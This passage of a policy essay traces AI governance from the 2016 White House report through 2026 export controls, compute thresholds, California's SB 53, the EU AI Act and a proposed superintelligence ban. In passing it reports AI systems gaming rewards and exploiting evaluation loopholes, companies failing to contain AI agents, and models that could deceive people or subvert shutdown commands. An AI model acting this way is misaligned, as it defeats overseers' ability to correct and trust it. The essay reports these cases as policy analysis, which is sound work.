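The council also made an argument that does not seem to depend on dates. It wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near-to-medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said officials should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If this is right, a government can act sensibly even though experts disagree about whether the fears are justified.

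Suppose a measure costs C and brings benefits worth B even if AGI never becomes dangerous. If AGI does become dangerous, which has probability p, the measure brings further benefits worth A. It is worth taking if B + pA is greater than C. The argument works when B alone is greater than C and A is not negative, because officials can then approve the measure without knowing p. When B is less than C, the decision depends on p and A, so officials can't avoid the debate about AGI.

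Safety research easily passes this test. The council borrowed an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about the practical difficulties of building a reliable cleaning robot. If designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision. The same fault would matter in both a household gadget and an AGI. Ten years later, Bengio and colleagues found that AI models were exploiting loopholes in their evaluations. Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 paper, spoke at one of the White House workshops and now runs Anthropic.

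Computer security also passes, because a government needs to keep intruders out whether they are people or machines. Hiring staff who understand the technology passes too. The Department of Transportation was already building expertise to write rules for self-driving cars and drones, and some of those experts could have moved on to harder problems.

The argument fails for measures that take a long time to prepare. A treaty that let countries inspect each other's data centres might take ten years to negotiate, in which case negotiators should have started by 2019 if AGI arrives in 2029. Officials who expected no AGI before 2036 could leave the treaty to their successors, which is presumably why the council limited its claim to the near-to-medium term. With that limit, the argument still depends on when AGI arrives.

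It also fails for measures that make sense only for AGI. For example, governments might agree in advance on what to do if a company reports that it has automated its own research. Such a plan would be nearly worthless if that never happened, so B is close to zero and the plan's value depends almost entirely on how likely that is.

The hardest case for the council is a policy that helps if the fears are unjustified but does harm if they are justified, so that A is negative. The council wanted more federal money for AI research in general, beyond the roughly $1.1 billion the government had spent on unclassified work in 2015. It quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". Faster progress would be welcome if AI is an ordinary technology, but it leaves people less time to prepare if they might lose control of AI.

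### Milestones that nobody had to act on

In case it was wrong, the council recommended that officials monitor progress, particularly any milestones suggesting that general AI was close, and report to senior leaders. It also wanted companies to tell the government when they expected to reach such milestones. President Obama made a similar proposal in *Wired*, saying that with suitable benchmarks "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see general AI coming and work out what to do.

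Researchers at the workshops suggested three kinds of milestone. One was success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all of a household's routine cleaning as well as a person could. Another was a single method that could do work previously requiring several methods. The last was a solution to a specific technical problem such as transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn others quickly. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might soon learn to write poetry in Russian.

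Robots still don't clean houses as well as people do, but language models have since passed the other two milestones, or come very close. One model can now translate, write poetry and program. No government seems to have treated this as the signal the council had in mind. The milestones were sensible, but the council hadn't decided what anyone should do when AI reached one. It did foresee that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor.

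### Replies to the White House

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AGI risk, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. It also published extracts from the written responses, in which people who disagreed about superintelligence often asked for similar research. Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four topics ready for funding, including how to supervise a system when people can't check everything it does. AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it too called research on safer AI urgent and wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. This is fairly good evidence for the council's argument on research.

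They agreed much less about regulation. AAAI suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep control. In *Public Interest Comment*, written for the libertarian Niskanen Center, Hagemann (2016) asked regulators to step in only once harm became "realistic enough" to justify it. He also warned that officials who speculated in public about worst cases would invite reckless regulation.

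According to *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016), the AI researcher Oren Etzioni opened the first workshop by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later and that jobs and privacy should come first. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who worked on ethics for an AI company, thought both sets of concerns could be addressed together. She argued that if researchers learned to explain the decisions of existing systems because citizens' rights required it, later systems would also be easier to understand.

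In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) raised a better objection to the council's argument. The council compared AI's promise with that of mobile computing, whereas Hibbard compared it with the evolution of the human brain. Both wanted openness, but the council asked for it mainly in systems that the government funded or used. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he wanted the government to search for powerful AI systems as it searches for nuclear weapons. People can therefore support the same kind of policy and still disagree greatly about how much of it is needed.

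### ChatGPT and the summits

In September 2021 the British government wrote in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. ChatGPT didn't yet exist, so the statement was probably prompted by researchers, many at Oxford and Cambridge, who had argued about the subject for years. It had little immediate effect, and in March 2023 the government still planned to leave AI to its existing regulators, without a new law.

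By then millions of people had tried OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of an AI imitation of his own voice, reading words that ChatGPT had written. He later quoted Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. The warning plainly wasn't about jobs. Blumenthal had a quotation from the earlier discussion of AGI risk, but apparently didn't understand the argument behind it.

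Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence, but Congress didn't create the agency. In October President Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.

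Britain moved faster, setting up a taskforce on advanced AI and holding a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test these models. The governments at the summit also commissioned the assessment that became the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio.

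The release of ChatGPT explains why all this happened in 2023 and not in 2021, but the earlier discussion of AGI risk is much of the reason governments discussed losing control of AI as well as jobs and copyright. That discussion had also trained people whom governments could hire. The American institute chose Paul Christiano, whose research Bostrom's institute had cited to the White House in 2016, to lead its work on AI safety.

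In February 2024, a House of Lords committee that had spent months studying language models concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated. It worried that the British government was focusing too narrowly on the most extreme dangers, and wanted more attention paid to copyright, competition and more immediate security risks. But it didn't rule out catastrophe, and it wanted the government to be able to recognise warning signs.

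### The change of tone in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The next month, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, but for different reasons. Britain said the text included too little about national security and how countries would govern AI in practice. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

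The government's tone changed more than its work did. Anthropic and OpenAI began letting the American institute test their models before release in 2024, and CAISI still does these tests, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. A new administration could quickly revoke an order, but it had less reason to dismiss people able to measure what a model could do, since they were useful whether officials worried about safety, security or competition with China. The council's 2016 argument therefore held up well on this point. Elsewhere, governments kept introducing binding rules, including California's SB 53 and the first duties on developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

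The United Nations was also slowly building an institution. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly meeting where governments would discuss its findings. Governments told the panel to inform policy without prescribing any, and to leave out military uses, much as David Baltimore had ruled out discussion of biological weapons at Asilomar. The panel has the value of including people from countries that don't build leading models, but it has no power over the countries and companies that do.

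### June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Trump administration responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

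The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that this was a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, because a compulsory system would need such a benchmark. The argument is persuasive for hacking, but the benchmark isn't required to measure whether people could lose control of a model, and outsiders can't check a classified test.

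Events soon overtook the order:

- **12 June:** The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both.
- **26 June:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. At about the same time, the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again.
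- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.
- **8 July:** News came that the administration had approved a broad release of GPT-5.6.
- **Early August:** The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but didn't publish it.

Governments normally use export controls to keep weapons and sensitive equipment from leaving the country. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend these controls to AI models and to providing access to them. The restriction covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Congress had never passed a law on when the government may withdraw an AI model, so officials used an existing law.

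The government had expert testers by then, but it isn't clear that anyone consulted them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, writes that officials justified the controls with verbal evidence and that nobody reported an expert-led evaluation. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and that they had assured the company the model was safe. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department may have had good secret evidence, but it acted ten days after Trump gave agencies 60 days to build a test, so it can't have waited for the result.

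Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that Anthropic's model may not have frightened officials very much. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic since the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and the controls could have been another way to punish it. The Defense Department was also fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". But the feud doesn't easily explain why the government then asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials may have feared the models' abilities and also enjoyed restraining a company they disliked.

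People with very different politics agree that the government's voluntary programme made government approval compulsory in practice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the author recalls predicting this when Trump signed the order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion, though it allows that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* that the framework was still secret on 13 October.

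The events of June 2026 do not fit well with Hagemann's warning that talk of doomsday would lead to reckless rules. The White House had said that it was not overseeing AI models because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. It then intervened more abruptly than Biden ever had. A government that refuses to discuss a danger in advance may still panic when the danger arrives, and will have fewer procedures to restrain its response.

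### From "hoax" to "Super Intelligence Force"

On 14 September Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). He compared the fears to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

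Two weeks later he invited the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), its main terms were that each company would set up strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check them, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text included a provision that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Amodei, who had spoken at a White House workshop ten years earlier, signed it and said that the technology had "very real risks" and that people were still discussing how to address them.

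On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026) explains that he had been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he had told agencies to use the new term. So the force deals with AI in general, and its name probably does not mean that the president had come to accept the warnings. Trump wanted it to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and he did not mention loss of control in the passage ABC News quotes.

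Trump's position still changed between the two announcements. In mid-September he was attacking people who wanted limits, and by October he had endorsed outside audits and put a senior official in charge of coordinating policy. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, at a time when people in both parties were opposing new data centres near their homes. Public pressure probably contributed more to the change than any new evidence about AGI.

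Incidents also played a part. After companies failed to contain some of their AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, said that the issues had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". Horvitz had already put the loss of control of AI systems on his list of topics in 2014, and one of the 2016 workshops was on safety and control. That work had produced researchers, tests and vocabulary, but no federal law requiring companies to report such incidents.

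Clayton's colleagues on the force include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them leads the office that has tested AI models since 2024, but they can call on it, and Trump said the force would consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The personnel office could also be useful. In June Trump had ordered it to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, the kind of preparation Brundage and Bryson recommended in 2016.

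### Powers that expert panels lack

A government can examine a company's internal information, while AAAI's panels and the International AI Safety Report depend largely on what companies publish or choose to share. Officials can ask for a model before its release and compare it with classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work. They can also legally require disclosure. Arnold wants companies to be required to report serious incidents and investigators to have the power to follow up. A reporting requirement also passes the council's test.

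A government can also stop an activity that a panel could only recommend stopping. The Commerce Department, for example, made two of the world's most capable models unavailable with one letter. A government can impose the same limit on every company in its territory, so that none loses customers by being careful. Only governments can make treaties that extend such limits to foreign rivals.

These powers are open to abuse. The Center for American Progress points out that, because the framework is secret, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. The center is a critic of Trump, but the problem would be the same under any president.

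Legislatures can check these powers in a way that scientists can't. The public learned that no other agency had reviewed the June decision when members of Congress questioned Kessler at a hearing on his department's budget. Several senators have also written to the administration asking for details of the framework. But legislators need advisers who understand a model to ask good questions about it, and those advisers are much easier to find before a crisis than in the ten days after an executive order.

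## How early ideas become fixed in law and go out of date

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. This was a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the computation used to train a model. Lawmakers usually measure that computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The number was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set better criteria, which it was to keep revising. The department had not replaced the number when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and eight months later California put the same threshold into a statute.

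A legislator who wants to regulate AI has to define which systems the law covers, and usually takes the definition from people who have discussed the subject for longer. Early discussion can therefore shape a law years before anyone drafts it, and rough guesses can end up in the law along with good ideas.

### From a worry to a statute

Early ideas usually start to become fixed in law when they get a name. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" depends on AI repeatedly designing better AI, which later writers called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted "Ban RSI" on X, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). In September he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement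 once and doesn't define it.

Drafters also need definitions, and they tend to borrow them. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The Sanders and Casar bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill's wording is similar, but it drops "greatly" and replaces "virtually all" with "most". A vague definition did little harm when Bostrom was describing the subject of a book, but in the bill the definition determines who has committed a crime that could carry up to 20 years in prison.

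An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set an even lower threshold, at systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. Within about three weeks, the proposal had changed from banning roughly AGI to banning something beyond it.

A company can rarely tell from words alone whether a law applies to it, so drafters look for a number. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that the reporting duties Biden imposed applied to systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. This probably made the threshold of 10^26 operations easier to accept, because no company had to report a model it had already built.

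Then somebody has to apply the number. The EU gave the job to a new AI Office, and Sanders and Casar want a cabinet department. Once companies have hired lawyers and set up procedures to deal with such an office, changing even a poor definition costs them money.

Lawmakers often have a good reason to copy existing rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended aligning standards between jurisdictions so that developers don't face a patchwork of rules. But a copied number can end up serving a different purpose. In Europe, 10^25 FLOP is the threshold for models whose developers must test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Stan found that in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, it is the threshold for models whose development must stop. The sponsors may have reached the figure independently, but there is no obvious reason why the same threshold should suit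 both purposes.

Congress avoided this problem with nanotechnology in 2003, when it ordered a study of self-replicating machines and left the rules for later.

### California's argument from the internet

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, and the working group published it in June 2025. The group argues that early choices about a technology create path dependence, because later designers build on them, and that opportunities to make policy are temporary. It wants developers and governments to assess risks early and build in safeguards, even against harms that nobody has yet observed.

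The working group's main example is the internet. Engineers wrote its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Security experts were worried quite early, and a 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself faster than he could stop it and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and received probation, a fine and community service. The working group writes that the weaknesses remained and were effectively locked in by the time the internet had become commercial.

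The group says the cost to the United States is "millions of dollars annually" and, in the next sentence, that consumers lose 0.9–4.1% of GDP. Even 0.9% of GDP is more than $250 billion a year, so either the first phrase must greatly understate the cost or the second figure is far too high.

The Morris worm is weaker evidence for lock-in than the working group suggests. It spread partly through a debugging feature left switched on in a common mail program and a bug in a program that showed who was logged in. These were mistakes in particular programs, and administrators fixed them within days. The worm also guessed weak passwords and used lists of machines that a computer would trust without a password. The lists are better evidence for lock-in, because the habit of keeping them dated from when everyone on the network knew everyone else.

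Email would have been a better example of path dependence. The standard that engineers adopted in the early 1980s let a sender put any address in the "from" line. By the time they had agreed on ways to check it, so many people depended on email that the checks had to be optional, and fraudsters still forge addresses more than forty years after the standard was adopted.

It's harder to show that an early law would have helped. In 1974, the year of those 339 crimes, the internet's forerunner linked only a few dozen sites, so most of the crimes can't have had much to do with it. A law based on them would have dealt with fraud on stand-alone computers. One of the 1976 article's suggestions was cheaper hardware, which legislators couldn't simply order. Strict security requirements might also have slowed the network's spread, and the working group acknowledges that its openness brought enormous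 benefits. But the Defense Department was paying for the network, so it could have asked for better security as a customer. The case is better evidence for using public money and technical standards early than for legislating early.

Some people who commented on a draft complained that the report's historical cases mostly described policy successes and left out failures. The NIH guidelines on gene splicing, which were too strict at first, would have been a useful addition.

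The claim about policy windows conflates political opportunities with technical ones. Political opportunities seem to come back, usually after a scare. For example, Washington lost interest in AI safety rules in January 2025 but was restricting individual models by June 2026. Technical opportunities may not return once hospitals, banks and armies have built their work around a system, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The working group said the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious if the people who expect the most extreme risks are right, but it was uncertain whether they were.

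When no one writes rules for a new danger, officials usually stretch an old rule to cover it. Prosecutors used an existing statute against Morris, and in June 2026 federal officials used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most capable AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

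Both Newsom and Wiener could cite the California report, which took no position on any bill. Since the veto, developers had found that a model often does better if it uses more computation on each answer, so the amount used in training had become a poorer guide to what a model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also shown that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computation. These developments supported Newsom's objection, but evidence of the dangers that worried Wiener had also grown. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

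Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Much of the old bill was still there.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations |
| Extra duties for large companies | None | For those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Written safety plan | Required | Required of large companies |
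| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Changing the definition | An agency could do it from 2027 | An agency recommends changes each year from 2027 |

The provisions that survived were mostly about information, which the working group had emphasised. It had recommended more openness, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm. The duties that would have constrained companies most directly had been removed.

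The compute threshold survived even though Newsom had objected to judging models by their size and the working group had advised against using training computation alone. Wiener added a revenue test, but the working group had also been wary of judging companies by ordinary business measures, since small companies can build powerful models and huge ones may only be experimenting. Both choices are defensible, because a company can estimate computation before it starts training and a revenue test spares start-ups the heavier duties. Still, Biden had adopted the number as a stopgap, and it's hard to explain without path dependence why it outlasted his order, a veto and a critical expert report.

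### What Europe left out in 2021

The EU AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques and regulated it mainly by use. Software that screened job applicants would have had to meet strict requirements because hiring was on a list of high-risk uses, while a spam filter would have faced almost none. There was a good case for defining laws by use, which Schuett (2019) had recommended in *A Legal Definition of AI* because many risks come from what people do with a system. Schuett also warned that new uses would almost certainly appear and that legislators would have to keep up.

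A general-purpose model has no particular use until someone gives it one, so it fitted badly into this scheme. The campaign group Future of Life Institute raised the problem in 2021, and member states began discussing it later that year. On 6 December 2022 they agreed on a position that covered general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so most of the drafting must have happened before then.

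ChatGPT made the subject much more urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models to its version of the law. In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct. A month later negotiators settled on a compromise under which all these developers would have some duties and those whose models posed a "systemic risk" would have more. The law presumes such a risk in any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

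The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 set these dates:

- **1 August 2024:** The Act enters into force.
- **2 February 2025:** Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, begin to apply.
- **2 August 2025:** Duties on developers of new general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission can enforce those duties with fines, and most rules on high-risk uses begin to apply.
- **2 August 2027:** Developers of older general-purpose models must comply, and rules begin to apply to high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices.

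In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and to August 2028 for AI in products. So the rules negotiators added late took effect before the ones central to the original proposal.

The Commission's proposed AI Act was seriously out of date 19 months after it was published. Supporters of waiting can fairly cite this as a warning. But the EU still had time to fix the problem, more because it was slow than because it had planned to. If it had passed the Act within a year, the new law would have contained almost nothing about the most important kind of AI. People who had been thinking about AGI were useful here because they were already used to the idea of a system without a fixed purpose.

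### How a compute threshold ages

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that better methods cut the requirement threefold every year. Training would take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A model with that capability would be over the American threshold today, but in three years it would be under the European one, which is ten times lower.

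If the compute needed for a capability starts at C and falls by a factor of r each year, it is C ÷ r^t after t years. It falls below a legal threshold L after log(C ÷ L) ÷ log(r) years. For example, if the requirement starts at 10^26 operations and falls threefold each year, it drops below 10^25 after about 2.1 years.

A threefold yearly fall is a reasonable assumption, but the true rate is uncertain. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their range was five to fourteen months, which means the computation needed for the capability would drop below the European line after 1.4 to 3.9 years. Skill at predicting text is also only a stand-in for the abilities that worry people, such as hacking, and the computation needed for those might fall faster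 or more slowly.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date in the opposite direction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found that the computation used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year. A threshold that only the largest models cross today will soon cover many ordinary ones. If both trends continue, a regulator would need to adjust the threshold very differently depending on its purpose.

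| Years from now | Line that keeps covering today's 10^26 capability | Line that keeps covering only the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,700. A legislature that tells officials to "keep the threshold up to date" without saying what the threshold is for therefore gives them very little guidance. Someone who fears that terrorists will use a model to design a virus should want the threshold to fall, because the danger doesn't go away when the model gets cheaper. Someone who fears losing control of the most capable system in the world can let it rise. Hacking falls somewhere in between, because a model that could break into most computers in 2026 will be less dangerous later if people have fixed the flaws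 it can find.

Other changes in how developers work make the compute count less meaningful. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers, and the working group says accounting for this is complex. It concluded that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter to pick out developers who deserve a closer look.

### Defining AGI for a court

Schuett proposed a more careful way to decide what a law should cover. A legal definition should include neither too much nor too little for its purpose, and it should be precise, understandable to the people it binds, easy to apply, and unlikely to need changing soon. Schuett concluded that no definition of "artificial intelligence" meets all these requirements. For example, a law that defines AI as anything that can achieve goals would cover pocket calculators, while one that defines it as a machine that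 can pass for a person in conversation would leave out self-driving cars.

Schuett therefore advised policymakers to leave the term out and instead choose a particular risk, find the property of a system that causes it, and define that property. The property might be how developers built the system, what people use it for, or what it can do. Most laws would need to combine two to four of these properties.

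AGI is an even worse legal term than AI because people disagree so much about what it means. It is unusually hard to define by use, because it is supposed to be able to do almost anything. Defining it by design is risky, since nobody knows whether the first AGI will resemble today's models. The remaining option is to define it by capabilities, but Schuett warned that a definition based on capabilities alone always covers things it shouldn't. For example, a law about machines that can physically act on their surroundings would apply to vending machines as well as industrial robots.

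If the risk is a loss of control after AI begins to improve itself, a legislature following Schuett's method might cover systems that can do AI research without human direction, took more than a certain amount of computation to train, and are being used by their developers to build more capable systems. The first criterion describes the danger. The second spares small developers from having to prove that they are exempt, and the third excludes a model that could do such research but only answers customers' questions.

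Even this definition would cause arguments. Schuett thought drafters could usually define a capability so that a system either has it or doesn't. That works for a robot arm, but doing research "without human direction" is a matter of degree. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, was very uncertain, so a court would struggle to get a clear yes or no from it.

### Whether the "precursor" traits describe today's AI

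Sanders and Casar faced the same problem and went much further. Their bill would ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Another of the six is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

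Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw systems that people already use. It bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the listed traits, even inside a company. Schlangen's best evidence is that the sponsors, when announcing the bill, warned that today's models could get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also a listed trait, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People could argue over whether doubling the pace of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a model that can automate the research would qualify under any reading of the word.

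Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This is consistent with Schlangen, because a law could ban every leading model and still allow thousands of simpler systems. A better defence is in the sponsors' early summary, under which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. A company might therefore be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden capability. That seems feasible for some capabilities, but much less so for speeding up AI research, which depends on the same programming skill that makes a model useful to everyone else.

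The bill seems to cover the leading models of 2026, on the wording that Schlangen quotes. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the sponsors want. Sanders said "You hit the brakes" in a statement that Stan quotes, and someone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous may be content to ban them. But in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promised a permanent ban on superintelligence and only a temporary pause for other advanced AI. A voter who heard that would not expect a separate ban, with no obvious end, on existing systems.

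A court could also strike down the law because it is vague. Schuett cites a 1926 US Supreme Court decision, which held that a criminal law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. People would have to guess what "could lead to" covers, since almost any improvement in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence. Guessing is riskier because the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Developers also often can't tell whether a model has a capability until the model exists, and by then they may already have broken the law.

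The bill does have supporters who know the technology, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes superintelligence seriously, praised the sponsors but wanted something "more measured". The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its definitions could still matter, because Casar pointed to this bill when an interviewer asked him how a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would work. He hopes the narrower version will attract Republicans, and they may adopt the original bill's definitions along with the idea.

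### Ways to keep a law current

The mildest remedy is a review clause, which requires someone to re-examine the law. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Regular reviews give the legislature a chance to fix mistakes, but it can ignore the recommendations. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would fall from 10^26 operations to nearly 10^25 over two ignored annual reviews.

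Delegating updates to officials is faster because they can change the law's details themselves. The EU lets the Commission move its 10^25 threshold or add other tests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results or whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models that don't meet the numerical criteria. SB 1047 would have given a Californian agency similar power over its definition, so in this respect the vetoed bill was better protected against going out of date than the one that passed.

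Officials who can tighten a rule quickly can also loosen it quickly or use it against a company they dislike, so they need a clear procedure for changing rules as well as the power to change them. NIH had no such procedure when it first needed to relax its gene-splicing guidelines.

Schuett and colleagues want regulators to start with broad principles, such as a duty to develop the most capable systems safely, and add specific rules as people learn what works. Principles go out of date more slowly than specific rules, but they are harder to enforce and leave companies less sure of what they must do. The proposal assumes that regulators who can't yet write good detailed rules can still judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. That is plausible, since a building inspector can spot a bad staircase without being an architect, but it requires inspectors who know a lot about AI. Schuett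 and colleagues therefore call for governments to build up that expertise urgently.

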